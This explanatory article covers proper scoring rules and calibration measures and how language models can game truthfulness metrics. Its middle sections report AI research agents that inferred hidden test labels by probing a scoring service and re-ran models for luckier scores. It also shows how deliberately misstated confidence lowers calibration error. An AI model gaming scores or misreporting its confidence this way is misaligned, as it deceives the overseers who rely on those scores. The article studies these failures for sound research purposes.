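# Proper scoring rules and the gaming of truthfulness and calibration metrics

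## Beliefs, reports and scores: what it means to game a truthfulness metric

A proper scoring rule grades probability forecasts so that forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they actually believe. The best-known one is the Brier score, which Glenn W. Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if it rained, 0 if it did not). Researchers now use the Brier score to grade language models. They also use many other measures of truthfulness and confidence that do not guarantee the best expected score for honest reports.

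The guarantee matters because developers train models to raise these scores and release the versions that score best. This favours an evasive or dishonest way of answering if it scores better than an honest one. Gaming a truthfulness metric means raising the score in such a way, without making the answers truer or the stated confidence more reliable. A training process that reinforces whatever scores well can produce this behaviour without anyone intending it.

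### Belief, report and label

A forecaster, whether a person or a model, starts with a belief, which is the probability it assigns to something such as rain tomorrow or its own answer being right. It then makes a report by giving that probability, giving a different one, or declining to answer. Later, a scorer compares the report with a label, which is the recorded outcome or the entry in an answer key. The report is honest if it equals the belief. A measure is incentive-compatible if no dishonest strategy has a better expected score than honesty.

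The scorer has access to the report and the label but not the belief, and with a language model it is not obvious what the belief is. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used a behavioural test in *The MASK Benchmark*. They asked a model about a fact three times in neutral terms, adding two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts, and counted the model as having a belief only if its answers agreed. Then they put the model in a situation that rewarded a false statement, and recorded a lie if the model's statement contradicted that belief.

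*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's internal states encode a fairly well-calibrated estimate of whether its answer is right along one direction. The verbalised confidence, the probability the model writes next to its answer, lies along another direction, almost at right angles to the first (cosine similarity below 0.04). Steering the written number towards the internal estimate improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. If the internal estimate counts as the belief, the original reports were dishonest in the technical sense, which does not require an intent to deceive.

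### Accuracy, calibration, honesty, informativeness

Suppose an examiner draws 100 questions at random from a large pool. A model answers correctly with probability 0.9 on 40% of the pool, 0.6 on another 30%, and 0.2 on the remaining 30%. The model distinguishes the three kinds of question, and its belief that an answer is correct equals the probability for that kind. On average it gets 36 + 18 + 6 = 60 questions right.

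Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, here 60%. It depends only on the answers, whatever probabilities the model attaches to them.

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so nine in ten of the answers it gives 90% are right. The model in the example is calibrated if it reports its beliefs, but it is also calibrated if it gives every answer 60%, because 60% of its answers are right.

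These two differ in honesty. The constant 0.6 matches the belief only on the middle group, so it misstates the belief on about 70 questions out of 100. An honest report can also be badly calibrated, as when a model faithfully reports a belief of 0.9 on answers that are right half the time.

Informativeness is how well the reports separate likely from unlikely. It is often measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher reported probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. With honest reports on the 100-question test, the right answer has the higher probability in 72% of such pairs and ties in 21%, so the AUROC is about 0.83. The constant report ties every pair and gets 0.5, the same as coin flips would.

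People often confuse honesty with truthfulness. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) defines honesty as stating what one believes and truthfulness as stating what is objectively true. A benchmark that checks statements only against labels cannot distinguish a lie from a mistake. It can also reward knowledge under the name of honesty, which Ren and colleagues criticize AI developers for doing. Across 27 models, they found that accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure fell (−0.60). Those models date from early 2025, and newer ones may well behave differently.

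The literature uses "calibration" in two senses. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses it for ranking right answers above wrong ones, which is the same as informativeness. Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from the frequency of correct answers. Both *CALIBER* (2026) and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) warn that a model can score well on this measure by always giving its average accuracy as its confidence.

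Confidence signals measured in real models can also have similar calibration error but different resolution, the part of the Brier score that rewards sorting questions into groups with different success rates. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the probability a model states, its behavioural consensus, and a signal from its internals. Their expected calibration errors (ECE, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency) ranged from 0.036 to 0.043, too close to distinguish statistically, but behavioural consensus had more than double the resolution of the stated probability. The pooled figures cover somewhat different questions for each signal, so the comparison is rough.

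A table in *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives a clearer example. The small model Qwen3 4B was much more accurate and much better calibrated on the GSM8K maths problems (92% correct, ECE 0.069) than on the TriviaQA trivia questions (54% correct, ECE 0.255). But its confidence was slightly better at picking out its errors on trivia, with an AUROC of 0.829 against 0.773 on maths.

### Goodhart's law

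Goodhart's law is the standard reason to doubt that improving one of these numbers will improve the others. Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing on monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind the law.

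In the regressional variant, selecting for a high score also selects for the noise in the score. Luck alone moves the number of right answers on the 100-question test by about five either way, so the top model in a large field is probably good and probably also lucky. In the simplest model, the score is the true quality plus normally distributed noise. If quality and noise contribute equally to the spread, a model that scores ten points above average is expected to be only five points better than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says this seems the easiest variant to beat, since Bayes' theorem gives the right discount. The problem can be harder if the noise occasionally produces huge errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the quality has, score and quality correlate negatively among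 the top scorers.

The extremal variant appears when optimisation pushes the score into a range where its usual link with the goal no longer holds. Among ordinary models, those that make fewer false statements may well know more. But *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on a measure that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so an automated grader may learn to reward length, and selecting answers by that grader's scores then yields longer answers of the same quality. The constant report of 0.6 is a similar case. Among honest forecasters, low calibration error indicates sound beliefs,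 but a model can also achieve it by overwriting its reports.

In the adversarial variant, an agent whose goal differs from the scorer's manipulates the score. The 2022 paper set this case aside because its models were too weak for such strategies, but models are now strong enough. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI research agents unlimited access to a scoring service that kept the labels hidden. The agents worked out that they could infer a label by changing a single answer and seeing whether the score rose. They did this for the five test items they were least sure of.

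### How a score becomes a target

Training is the most direct way for a model to come to game a metric. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model towards those that score higher. Truthfulness and calibration scores can serve as that reward, and *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) recommends optimising calibration this way. If the reward has a flaw, training also teaches the model to exploit it.

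A score also becomes a target when developers train several versions of a model and keep the one that scores best. This selection alone can cause regressional Goodhart, even if no version was trained on the score. Public leaderboards add an incentive to select this way. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. It found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result, and it counted 27 private versions from Meta before the Llama 4 release. Chatbot Arena measures preference rather than truth, but the same practice would inflate any noisy truthfulness score.

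Calibration may soon face this pressure too. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) call for every subfield of language research to report a calibration score alongside its main performance metric, and point out that most benchmarks already collect the necessary data. This seems a sensible way to find badly calibrated models, but it would also lead developers to compete on calibration error. Accuracy is a discouraging precedent because, as Kalai and colleagues argue, most current benchmarks reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

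The newest route is automated search by AI agents. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned teams of five agents to one behavioural failure at a time. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The targets for concealing uncertainty included the ECE of verbalised confidence and AbstentionBench, which tests whether models decline unanswerable questions, while those for deception came from MASK.

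Much of the improvement was real. For all ten failures studied, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers had built in defences that seem to have mattered, such as scoring several benchmarks at once and rejecting methods that damaged general ability. When one team had only one benchmark to optimise for, on resisting malicious instructions hidden in data, its top method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score there. It closed 2% of the gap on one related benchmark and widened the gap by 12% on another.

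Goodhart effects still appeared. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 proposed methods as cheating, and 26 of those consisted of re-running the same model in the hope of a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Chen and colleagues acknowledge that even without cheating, the best of roughly 150 noisy results makes its method look better than it is.

The extremal variant appeared in a larger run on a 32-billion-parameter model, in which an AI auditor rated the model on ten kinds of bad behaviour. The highest-scoring submission closed 74% of the gap on concealing uncertainty and 49% on deception, compared with 43% and 23% for the best accepted submission. The researchers rejected the highest-scoring submission only because a separate check showed that it refused too many harmless requests.

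Wen and colleagues saw a similar mixture on a different problem, which was to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Human researchers had reached 0.23 on the main score, and the agents raised it to 0.97 in five days, partly with methods that carried over to new datasets. Agents also tried many random seeds and kept whichever happened to score best. When the researchers tried one top-performing idea on a production-scale model, the gain was within the noise. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the mistakes agents still make under optimisation pressure tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch.

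### Four strategies for the 100-question test

A strategy here is a rule for turning beliefs into reports. The model in the example has correct beliefs, so if a dishonest or evasive strategy does better than honesty, the problem is with the score. These are four strategies it might follow, with their average results on 100 questions.

| Strategy | Stated probabilities | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
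|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Honest reports | 0.9, 0.6 or 0.2, by group | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| One constant report | 0.6 on every answer | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Abstaining on the hardest group | 0.9 or 0.6, by group | 54 | 16 | 30 |
| Abstaining on everything | none | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Honest and constant reports differ only in their probabilities, so any score computed from the answers alone is the same for both. Abstaining on the hardest group, a form of selective answering, lowers accuracy from 60% to 54% if the scorer counts all 100 questions, but raises it to 77% if the scorer counts only the 70 or so that the model answered.

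Benchmark designers have to decide explicitly how to score refusals. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asks for an answer to a four-option question and a probability, and it scores every explicit refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence. A model that refused every question would therefore get the same score as one that guessed at random and reported 25% confidence. Excluding refusals would have inflated the scores of the models that refuse most often on difficult questions.

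## Proper scoring rules and why honesty maximises them

Which of these strategies scores best depends on the measure. Under the Brier score, honest reports beat every other way of stating the probabilities, and a little algebra shows why. Suppose a model believes that its answer is right with probability p, and reports q. Its loss is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. By the model's own belief, the expected loss is

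p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right does not contain q, so the report does not affect it. The second term is zero when the report equals the belief and positive otherwise. The honest report is therefore the unique best one, whatever the belief is.

On the 100-question test, honest reports have an average loss of 0.4 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.24 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.156. Reporting 0.6 on every answer gives 0.24, and claiming certainty every time gives 0.40, which is the share of wrong answers.

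### Brier's problem and the general definition

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that weather forecasters often found it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to predict the weather. He called forecasting for the score "playing the system" and wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to do it. His score adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it ranges from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern Brier score.

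Brier illustrated his rule with ten real forecasts, which scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who could not tell them apart could do no better than say 30% every time, which would give a worse score of 0.42. Brier wrote that a forecaster was "fooling nobody but himself" if he put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

Brier's paper does not prove everything it claims. In *Convexity and incentive design*, a set of lecture notes on economic theory, Border finds Brier's argument hard to follow and credits the statistician I. J. Good with proving, soon afterwards, that honest forecasts maximise the expected value of a different score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) attributes the general definition of a proper scoring rule, given in 1956, to John McCarthy, the computer scientist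 who designed Lisp. The name "proper" apparently dates from 1968.

Write S(q; p) for the loss that a forecaster with belief p expects from reporting q. The score is proper if

S(p; p) ≤ S(q; p) for every belief p and every report q,

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when q = p. The inequality has to hold for every belief because the scorer does not know which one the forecaster has. Many authors write scores as rewards instead of losses, which turns the inequality round and changes nothing else.

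The word "strictly" matters because a scoring rule can be proper without penalising dishonesty. As Border points out, a rule that gives everyone the same score is proper, since honesty never lowers a forecaster's score. Accuracy has a milder form of the same defect. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) discusses a zero-one score, which rewards a forecaster whenever the outcome they called most likely occurs. This score is proper but not strictly proper, because a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.9 scores just as well by reporting 0.51.

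The same algebra applies if p is the actual frequency of right answers instead of the belief. Someone who sincerely believes 0.9 about answers that are right half the time has an average Brier loss of 0.41, against 0.25 for someone who knows the true frequency. So a strictly proper score gives forecasters a reason to state their beliefs and, over many questions, favours those whose beliefs are accurate.

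### Logarithmic, spherical and linear scores

The logarithmic score, which Good proposed in 1952, gives a reported probability q a loss of −ln q if the answer is right and −ln(1 − q) if it is wrong. If the forecaster believes the probability is p, the expected loss changes with q at the rate (q − p)/(q(1 − q)). This rate is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p, so the expected loss is lowest when q = p.

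The spherical score, which comes from psychology, gives a reward of q/√(q² + (1 − q)²) for a right answer and (1 − q)/√(q² + (1 − q)²) for a wrong one. To see why it is proper, we can draw the belief as an arrow from the origin to (p, 1 − p) and the report as an arrow from the origin to (q, 1 − q). The expected reward is the length of the belief arrow times the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. It is greatest when they point the same way, which happens only if q = p, since each pair of coordinates sums to 1.

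A linear score rewards exaggeration, although it looks simpler and fairer than any of these. It equals the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, so she scores q for a right answer and 1 − q for a wrong one. If her belief is p, her expected score is (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q, a straight line in q. When p is above one half, the line rises all the way to q = 1. A forecaster who believes 0.6 expects 0.52 from reporting 0.6 and 0.60 from claiming certainty.

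Gneiting and Raftery show that the linear score fails for continuous quantities too. A forecaster whose belief is a bell curve expects a better score from reporting a narrow uniform distribution around the peak. It is easy to use the linear score by mistake, because averaging the absolute error |q − outcome| instead of the squared error is equivalent to it.

These are the average results on the 100-question test. Losses are better when low, and rewards when high.

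| Reports | Brier loss | Log loss | Spherical reward | Linear reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Honest (0.9, 0.6 or 0.2) | 0.156 | 0.482 | 0.826 | 0.688 |
| 0.6 on every answer | 0.240 | 0.673 | 0.721 | 0.520 |
| 1 on every answer | 0.400 | infinite | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Beliefs rounded to 0 or 1 | 0.220 | infinite | 0.780 | 0.780 |

Honest reports are best in the first three columns. Under the linear score, a model does better by rounding all its beliefs to certainties.

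In the 1960s, researchers in Japan, Europe and the United States independently developed scores of this kind for measuring a person's subjective probabilities. Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, brought this work together and extended it. They wanted to score test questions so that a student at any level of knowledge maximises her expected score only by stating her honest probabilities. For questions with two possible answers, they gave a method that generates a practically unlimited number of such scoring systems. With three or more answers, the logarithmic score (up to rescaling) is the only such system that depends solely on the probability the student gave to the correct answer.

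Shuford and colleagues also covered questions where the student writes her own answer, which is closer to what a language model does, and found that these need only a minor change to the score. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the change as a constant bonus for a correct answer. Without it, a model could get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence.

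### A curve and its tangent lines

The proofs so far use a different method for each score, but one picture applies to them all. For the Brier score, let the reward be the negative of the loss. An honest forecaster's expected reward, plotted against her belief, forms a shallow bowl with height 0 at beliefs of 0 and 1 and its lowest point, −0.25, at one half.

The tangent at 0.9 is the straight line that just touches the bowl there. Its height at the right-hand edge of the plot is −0.01, the reward for reporting 0.9 when the event happens. Its height at the left-hand edge is −0.81, the reward for that report when the event doesn't happen. In between, the line's height at any belief is the expected reward for someone with that belief who reports 0.9.

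Choosing a report therefore means choosing a tangent line. A forecaster who believes 0.6 expects −0.33 if she chooses the line that touches the bowl at 0.9, and −0.24 if she chooses the one that touches it at 0.6. She can't do better than −0.24, because the bowl lies above each tangent except at the point where they touch. The difference of 0.09 is the (q − p)² term in the earlier formula.

Any convex (bowl-shaped) curve G can replace the Brier curve. The reward is G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q) if the event happens and G(q) − qG′(q) if it does not, where G′ is the slope of G. The expected reward is then G(q) + (p − q)G′(q), which is the height at p of the tangent to G at q.

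Conversely, every proper score comes from a convex function, apart from some technical exceptions. Under any score, the expected reward for a fixed report is a straight line when plotted against the forecaster's belief. If the score is proper, an honest report gives the highest expected reward at every belief, so the honest forecaster's expected reward follows the upper edge of these lines, which is always convex.

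The picture also shows the flaws in weaker scores. The curve for the zero-one score is a V with its point at one half. All reports above one half have the same arm of the V as their tangent, so they get the same expected score. Under the linear score, the line for a report of 0.6 lies below that V at every belief except one half, so at any other belief the forecaster can expect a higher score by reporting 0 or 1.

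McCarthy stated this theorem in 1956 without a proof. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled asking how to pay a weatherman so that he reveals his actual probabilities. He added that a colleague had found an error in the case of only two possible kinds of weather, but that he himself had lost interest and never understood exactly what the problem was. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (Hendrickson and Buehler, 1971) generalised the result using convex analysis, and the statistician Leonard Savage published his version for finite lists of outcomes the same year. Gneiting and Raftery later made Savage's version rigorous and extended the theorem to outcomes of any kind, such as temperatures.

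### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

The average Brier loss splits into three parts. Sort the answers into groups that received the same report. The calibration term is the average squared gap between each group's report and the share of its answers that are right. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share. Uncertainty is the overall share times one minus itself. Then

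Brier loss = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty

On the 100-question test, 60% of the answers are right, so the uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for every strategy that answers all the questions. Always reporting 0.6 gives a calibration term of zero, but the resolution is also zero because all the answers fall in one group, so the loss is 0.24. Honest reports are just as well calibrated and have a resolution of 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.4² = 0.084, which reduces the loss to 0.156. Always claiming certainty adds a calibration term of 0.16 and also has zero resolution, so the loss rises to 0.40.

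A miscalibrated forecaster can therefore beat a calibrated one. Suppose the model exaggerates by reporting 1, 0.6 and 0 for its three kinds of question. Its calibration term is 0.016, but it keeps its full resolution, so its loss is 0.172, much lower than the loss from always reporting 0.6.

Brier made the same point in 1950 with a longer series of 85 rain forecasts. When the forecasters gave rain a probability of 80% or more, it rained only half the time, so he advised them to adjust their scale. He also warned that forecasts can match observed frequencies well without being useful, and said that the most useful forecasts are generally near 0 or 1. Waghmare and Ziegel give the same three-part split for proper scores in general.

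A weather forecaster cannot affect the uncertainty term, but for a model that reports confidence in its own answers, the term depends on how often the model is right. A weak model that gets 5% of its answers right and always reports 5% confidence has a Brier loss of 0.0475, far better than the 0.156 of the more knowledgeable model in the example. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations. Two models that answer the same questions with different accuracy do not meet this condition, because they forecast different events.

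### How much a confident error costs

The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper, but they treat confident mistakes very differently.

| Confidence stated in a wrong answer | Brier loss | Log loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

When an event doesn't happen, raising its forecast probability above 90% can increase the Brier loss only from 0.81 to 1, while each additional nine (from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9%) adds about 2.3 to the log loss. A forecaster who believes 99% and reports 100% raises her expected Brier loss by only 0.0001, but her expected log loss becomes infinite.

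Gneiting and Raftery explain the difference in terms of decisions based on probabilities. Most proper scores for yes-or-no events are equivalent to a weighted sum of losses from simple decisions, such as whether to answer or abstain, each made by comparing the probability with a threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score weights a threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), so a decision with a 99% threshold counts about 25 times as much as one with a 50% threshold.

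As a result, the two scores can rank the same forecasters in opposite orders. Suppose two models are each right 98% of the time, but one always states 99.99% confidence and the other 90%. The Brier score ranks the first model higher, because its misstatement adds a penalty of 0.0004 per answer, against 0.0064 for the second. The logarithmic score ranks the second higher, with a penalty of 0.051 against 0.086 for the first. Waghmare and Ziegel note that such disagreements between proper scores persist even with infinite data, and that a scorer should choose a rule to suit the application.

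If people will rely on the difference between 99% and 99.9%, the logarithmic score seems the better choice. But a single forecast made with complete certainty outweighs any number of good ones if it is wrong or wrongly labelled. A scorer can limit the damage by clipping reports, for instance by treating anything above 99.9% as 99.9%. The score stays proper but no longer distinguishes between reports beyond the limit. Capping the loss itself would make the score improper. With a cap of 3, a forecaster who believes 99% expects a loss of 0.040 if she reports 99% and 0.030 if she claims certainty.

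The logarithmic score also penalises overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. For a belief of 0.8, the expected penalty relative to honest reporting is 0.044 for reporting 0.9 and 0.026 for reporting 0.7, whereas under the Brier score both are 0.01. Tan and colleagues built rewards that penalise one direction less, and found that models trained on them tended to err in that direction. Honest reporting maximised the expected value of all these rewards, so the bias presumably arose because the models had not fully learned to report honestly.

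### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that forecasters only want to maximise their expected score. A pass mark is enough to break this assumption. Suppose a student passes a one-question test if her Brier loss is at most 0.1, and she believes her answer is 60% likely to be right. If she honestly reports 60%, her loss is at least 0.16, so she fails. If she reports 70%, she passes whenever her answer is right. In *Rationale of Computer-Administered Admissible Probability Measurement*, Shuford and Brown (1974) studied how prizes and cutoffs like this could affect students who take tests with proper scores. A contest that only the top scorer wins can distort reports similarly.

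The theorem also assumes that the forecaster cannot affect the outcome. A forecaster who can affect it may lower her expected loss by making it more predictable.

The scorer must also fix the questions in advance. If a model can skip questions and the scorer averages only over those it answers, honest reporting alone no longer gives the best score. The model in the example could cut its Brier loss from 0.156 to 0.09 by answering only the questions where its belief is 0.9.

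Finally, the scorer has to use the score as it is. Meteorologists often convert an average loss into a skill score, which is based on dividing that loss by the loss of a reference forecast, such as the long-run frequency of rain. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even if the underlying score is proper. If the reference comes from the same sample, for instance, the divisor depends on the outcomes and gives some of them more weight than others. For the Brier score, the gain from exploiting this becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

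### Risk aversion and misunderstanding

Economists pay people for their forecasts in experiments, and people are often averse to risk. Suppose the payment is $100 times one minus the Brier loss. A person who believes an event has a 90% chance of happening and says so gets $99 if it happens and $19 if it does not. If she says 83% instead, she gets about $97 or $31. Her expected payment is slightly lower, but she loses less if the event does not happen. For someone whose satisfaction grows with the square root of the payment, 83% is about the best report.

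An experimenter who knew how each person valued money could adjust the payments to correct for risk aversion. The usual solution, which doesn't require that knowledge, is to pay in lottery tickets. The binarized scoring rule offers one fixed prize and uses the score to set the chance of winning it, for example as one minus the Brier loss. Because the only outcomes are winning and not winning, a person who prefers winning and weighs outcomes by their probabilities wants the highest overall chance of the prize, however risk-averse she is, and she gets it by reporting honestly.

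The theory is sound, but people do not behave as it predicts. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested the lottery method in the laboratory and found that people who were told about the incentives gave less truthful reports. When people chose directly among the lotteries, without being asked for a belief, most did not choose the theoretically best one. Reports erred systematically towards the centre.

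*Belief Elicitation* (2020), an earlier working paper by the same economists, asked participants to report a probability they already knew. With transparent incentives, more than 40% of the reports were wrong and only 15% of participants told the truth consistently. Participants told the truth most often when the experimenters did not reveal the numbers behind the incentives.

The economists attribute the false reports to a biased perception of the incentives. For example, someone whose belief is 90% and who reports it honestly has a 99% chance of the prize if the event happens and a 19% chance if it does not. Reporting 80% changes these to 96% and 36%. Losing 3 points to gain 17 could look worthwhile to someone who forgets that the gain applies only one time in ten. The misreport actually lowers the overall chance of winning by one percentage point, which is easy to miss. *Evaluating Behavioral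 Incentive Compatibility* (2024), a later review by the same three economists, concludes that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs discourage truthful reports in practice.

These results are good evidence that showing people a proper score is not enough to make them report honestly. They apply less directly to a model trained by reinforcement learning, since training favours whatever gets more reward on average, whether or not the model understands the rule. But a model also has little incentive to move from a nearly honest report to an honest one. If its belief is 0.9, reporting 0.85 raises the expected Brier loss by only 0.0025. Even when both reports are scored on the same answers, that difference takes nearly 600 answers to reach two standard errors.

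## Calibration error and how misreporting can lower it

The Brier score mixes calibration with resolution and uncertainty, so researchers who only want to know whether a model's probabilities match observed frequencies usually compute a calibration error instead. Unlike the Brier score, calibration error falls to zero for a well-calibrated forecaster on a large enough test, which makes it easy to interpret. But a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can often lower its calibration error by reporting different ones.

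### ECE, bins and smooth calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into groups that received the same report. For each group it takes the gap between the report and the share of right answers, and it averages these gaps in proportion to group size:

ECE = Σ (n_q / n) × |f_q − q|

Here n is the number of answers, n_q is the number that received the report q, f_q is the share of those that were right, and the sum runs over all reported values.

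Grouping answers by their exact reported probability works badly if a model outputs many decimal places, because hardly any two answers then share a report. Binned ECE divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and compares the average report in each interval with the share of correct answers there. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used bins of equal width and made binned ECE their main measure, and many later researchers followed them.

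Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) point out in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that both versions can jump when the reports barely change. A forecaster who gives 50% to ten events, five of which happen, has an ECE of zero. If she had instead given 49.99% to the five that happened and 50.01% to the others, her ECE would have been about 0.5.

Smooth calibration error removes these jumps. Both it and the ECE can be computed by giving each reported value a weight between −1 and 1, multiplying each answer's error (the outcome minus the report) by the weight of its report, and averaging the results. The ECE is the largest average that any choice of weights can produce. Smooth calibration error is the largest average possible when the weights of two reports can differ by no more than the reports themselves do. The reports of 49.99% and 50.01% then get almost the same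 weight, so their errors cancel.

Each of these measures has a population value, the value it would take on an unlimited supply of questions. A forecaster who honestly reports accurate beliefs has a population ECE of zero. On a finite test, the share of right answers usually differs by chance from the reported probability, so the same forecaster's sample ECE is almost always positive. Developers see and optimise only the sample value, and some dishonest reports make that value less sensitive to chance.

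### Reporting the base rate

On the 100-question test, the model can lower its expected ECE by stating 0.6, its average accuracy, as its confidence in every answer. The number of right answers among n questions, each with success probability p, has a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). Under a normal approximation, this number differs from its expected value by about 0.8 standard deviations on average.

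| Group | Questions | Standard deviation | Average miss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Honest report of 0.9 | 40 | 1.90 | 1.51 |
| Honest report of 0.6 | 30 | 2.68 | 2.14 |
| Honest report of 0.2 | 30 | 2.19 | 1.75 |
| Constant report of 0.6 | 100 | 4.90 | 3.91 |

The three honest groups miss by 5.40 answers in total, which gives honest reports an expected ECE of about 0.054, compared with about 0.039 for the constant report. The constant report's ECE is lower because it pools the groups, so extra right answers in one group can offset missing ones in another. Honest reports keep the groups separate, so both errors count in full.

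A model that sees the whole test before it answers can lower its expected ECE further, to about 0.032, by reporting on every question its average belief over those particular 100 questions. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that replacing every report with the average of all the reports cannot raise the ECE, the binned ECE or the smooth calibration error, whatever the outcomes are.

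Misreporting can lower ECE greatly when the honest forecaster makes fine distinctions. In one of their examples, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, so almost no two honest reports are the same. Each answer then forms its own group, where the share of right answers is either 0 or 1 and therefore at least 1/3 away from the report. The honest forecaster's ECE is thus at least 1/3 (about 0.48 on average), however long the test is. Always reporting 0.5 gives an ECE of about 0.004 on 10,000 questions. Even always reporting 0.6, which is miscalibrated, gives only about 0.1.

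Smooth calibration error shrinks this advantage without removing it. Hartline and colleagues work through a test with two events whose true probabilities are 25% and 75%. If both events happen or neither does, an honest forecaster and one who says 50% both times each get an error of 0.5. If only one happens, the constant forecaster gets zero, while the honest one gets 0.0625 or 0.1875, depending on which event it was. The expected error is 0.234 for the honest forecaster and 0.1875 for the constant one. On tests that reveal all outcomes at the end, however, an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest possible expected error.

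### The number of bins

Binning also narrows the gap, and fewer bins narrow it more. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, estimate that with m bins and n answers the honest forecaster's error is on the order of √(m/n), compared with 1/√n for a constant forecaster, who uses only one bin. In the example with probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3, ten equal bins reduce the honest forecaster's ECE on 10,000 questions from 0.48 to about 0.008, which is still about twice the constant forecaster's.

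Using very few bins can hide calibration errors. Suppose a model reports 85% on answers that are right 95% of the time, and 95% on equally many answers that are right 85% of the time. With ten equal bins, its population ECE is 0.10. With five, both reports fall in the bin from 80% to 100%, the errors cancel, and the ECE is zero.

The number of bins can even reverse a ranking. Lu and colleagues compared image classifiers that had the same architecture but were trained on different amounts of data. When they changed the number of bins from 5 to 2,000, the relationship between a classifier's ECE and its predictive quality changed direction. A developer who picks the number of bins after seeing the results therefore has another way to lower the ECE without improving the model.

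### Patching past errors

The base-rate strategy works even if the examiner reveals no labels until the end. When outcomes arrive one at a time, a forecaster can also use later reports to offset the calibration errors left by earlier ones. Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, give an example with blocks of three steps. In each block, the first outcome is a fair coin toss, the second is always 0, and the third is always 1. The forecaster knows this pattern.

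| Forecaster | Coin toss | Certain 0 | Certain 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Honest | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Strategic, if the toss gave 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Strategic, if the toss gave 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The strategic forecaster reports 1/2 twice in every block, once before a 1 and once before a 0. Her other reports are always exactly right, so her ECE is zero. Over 100 blocks, the number of heads in the honest forecaster's coin tosses typically differs from 50 by about four, which gives an ECE of about 0.013. But the strategic forecaster's average Brier loss is 0.167, twice the honest forecaster's, because in each block she reports 1/2 for an outcome she knows for certain.

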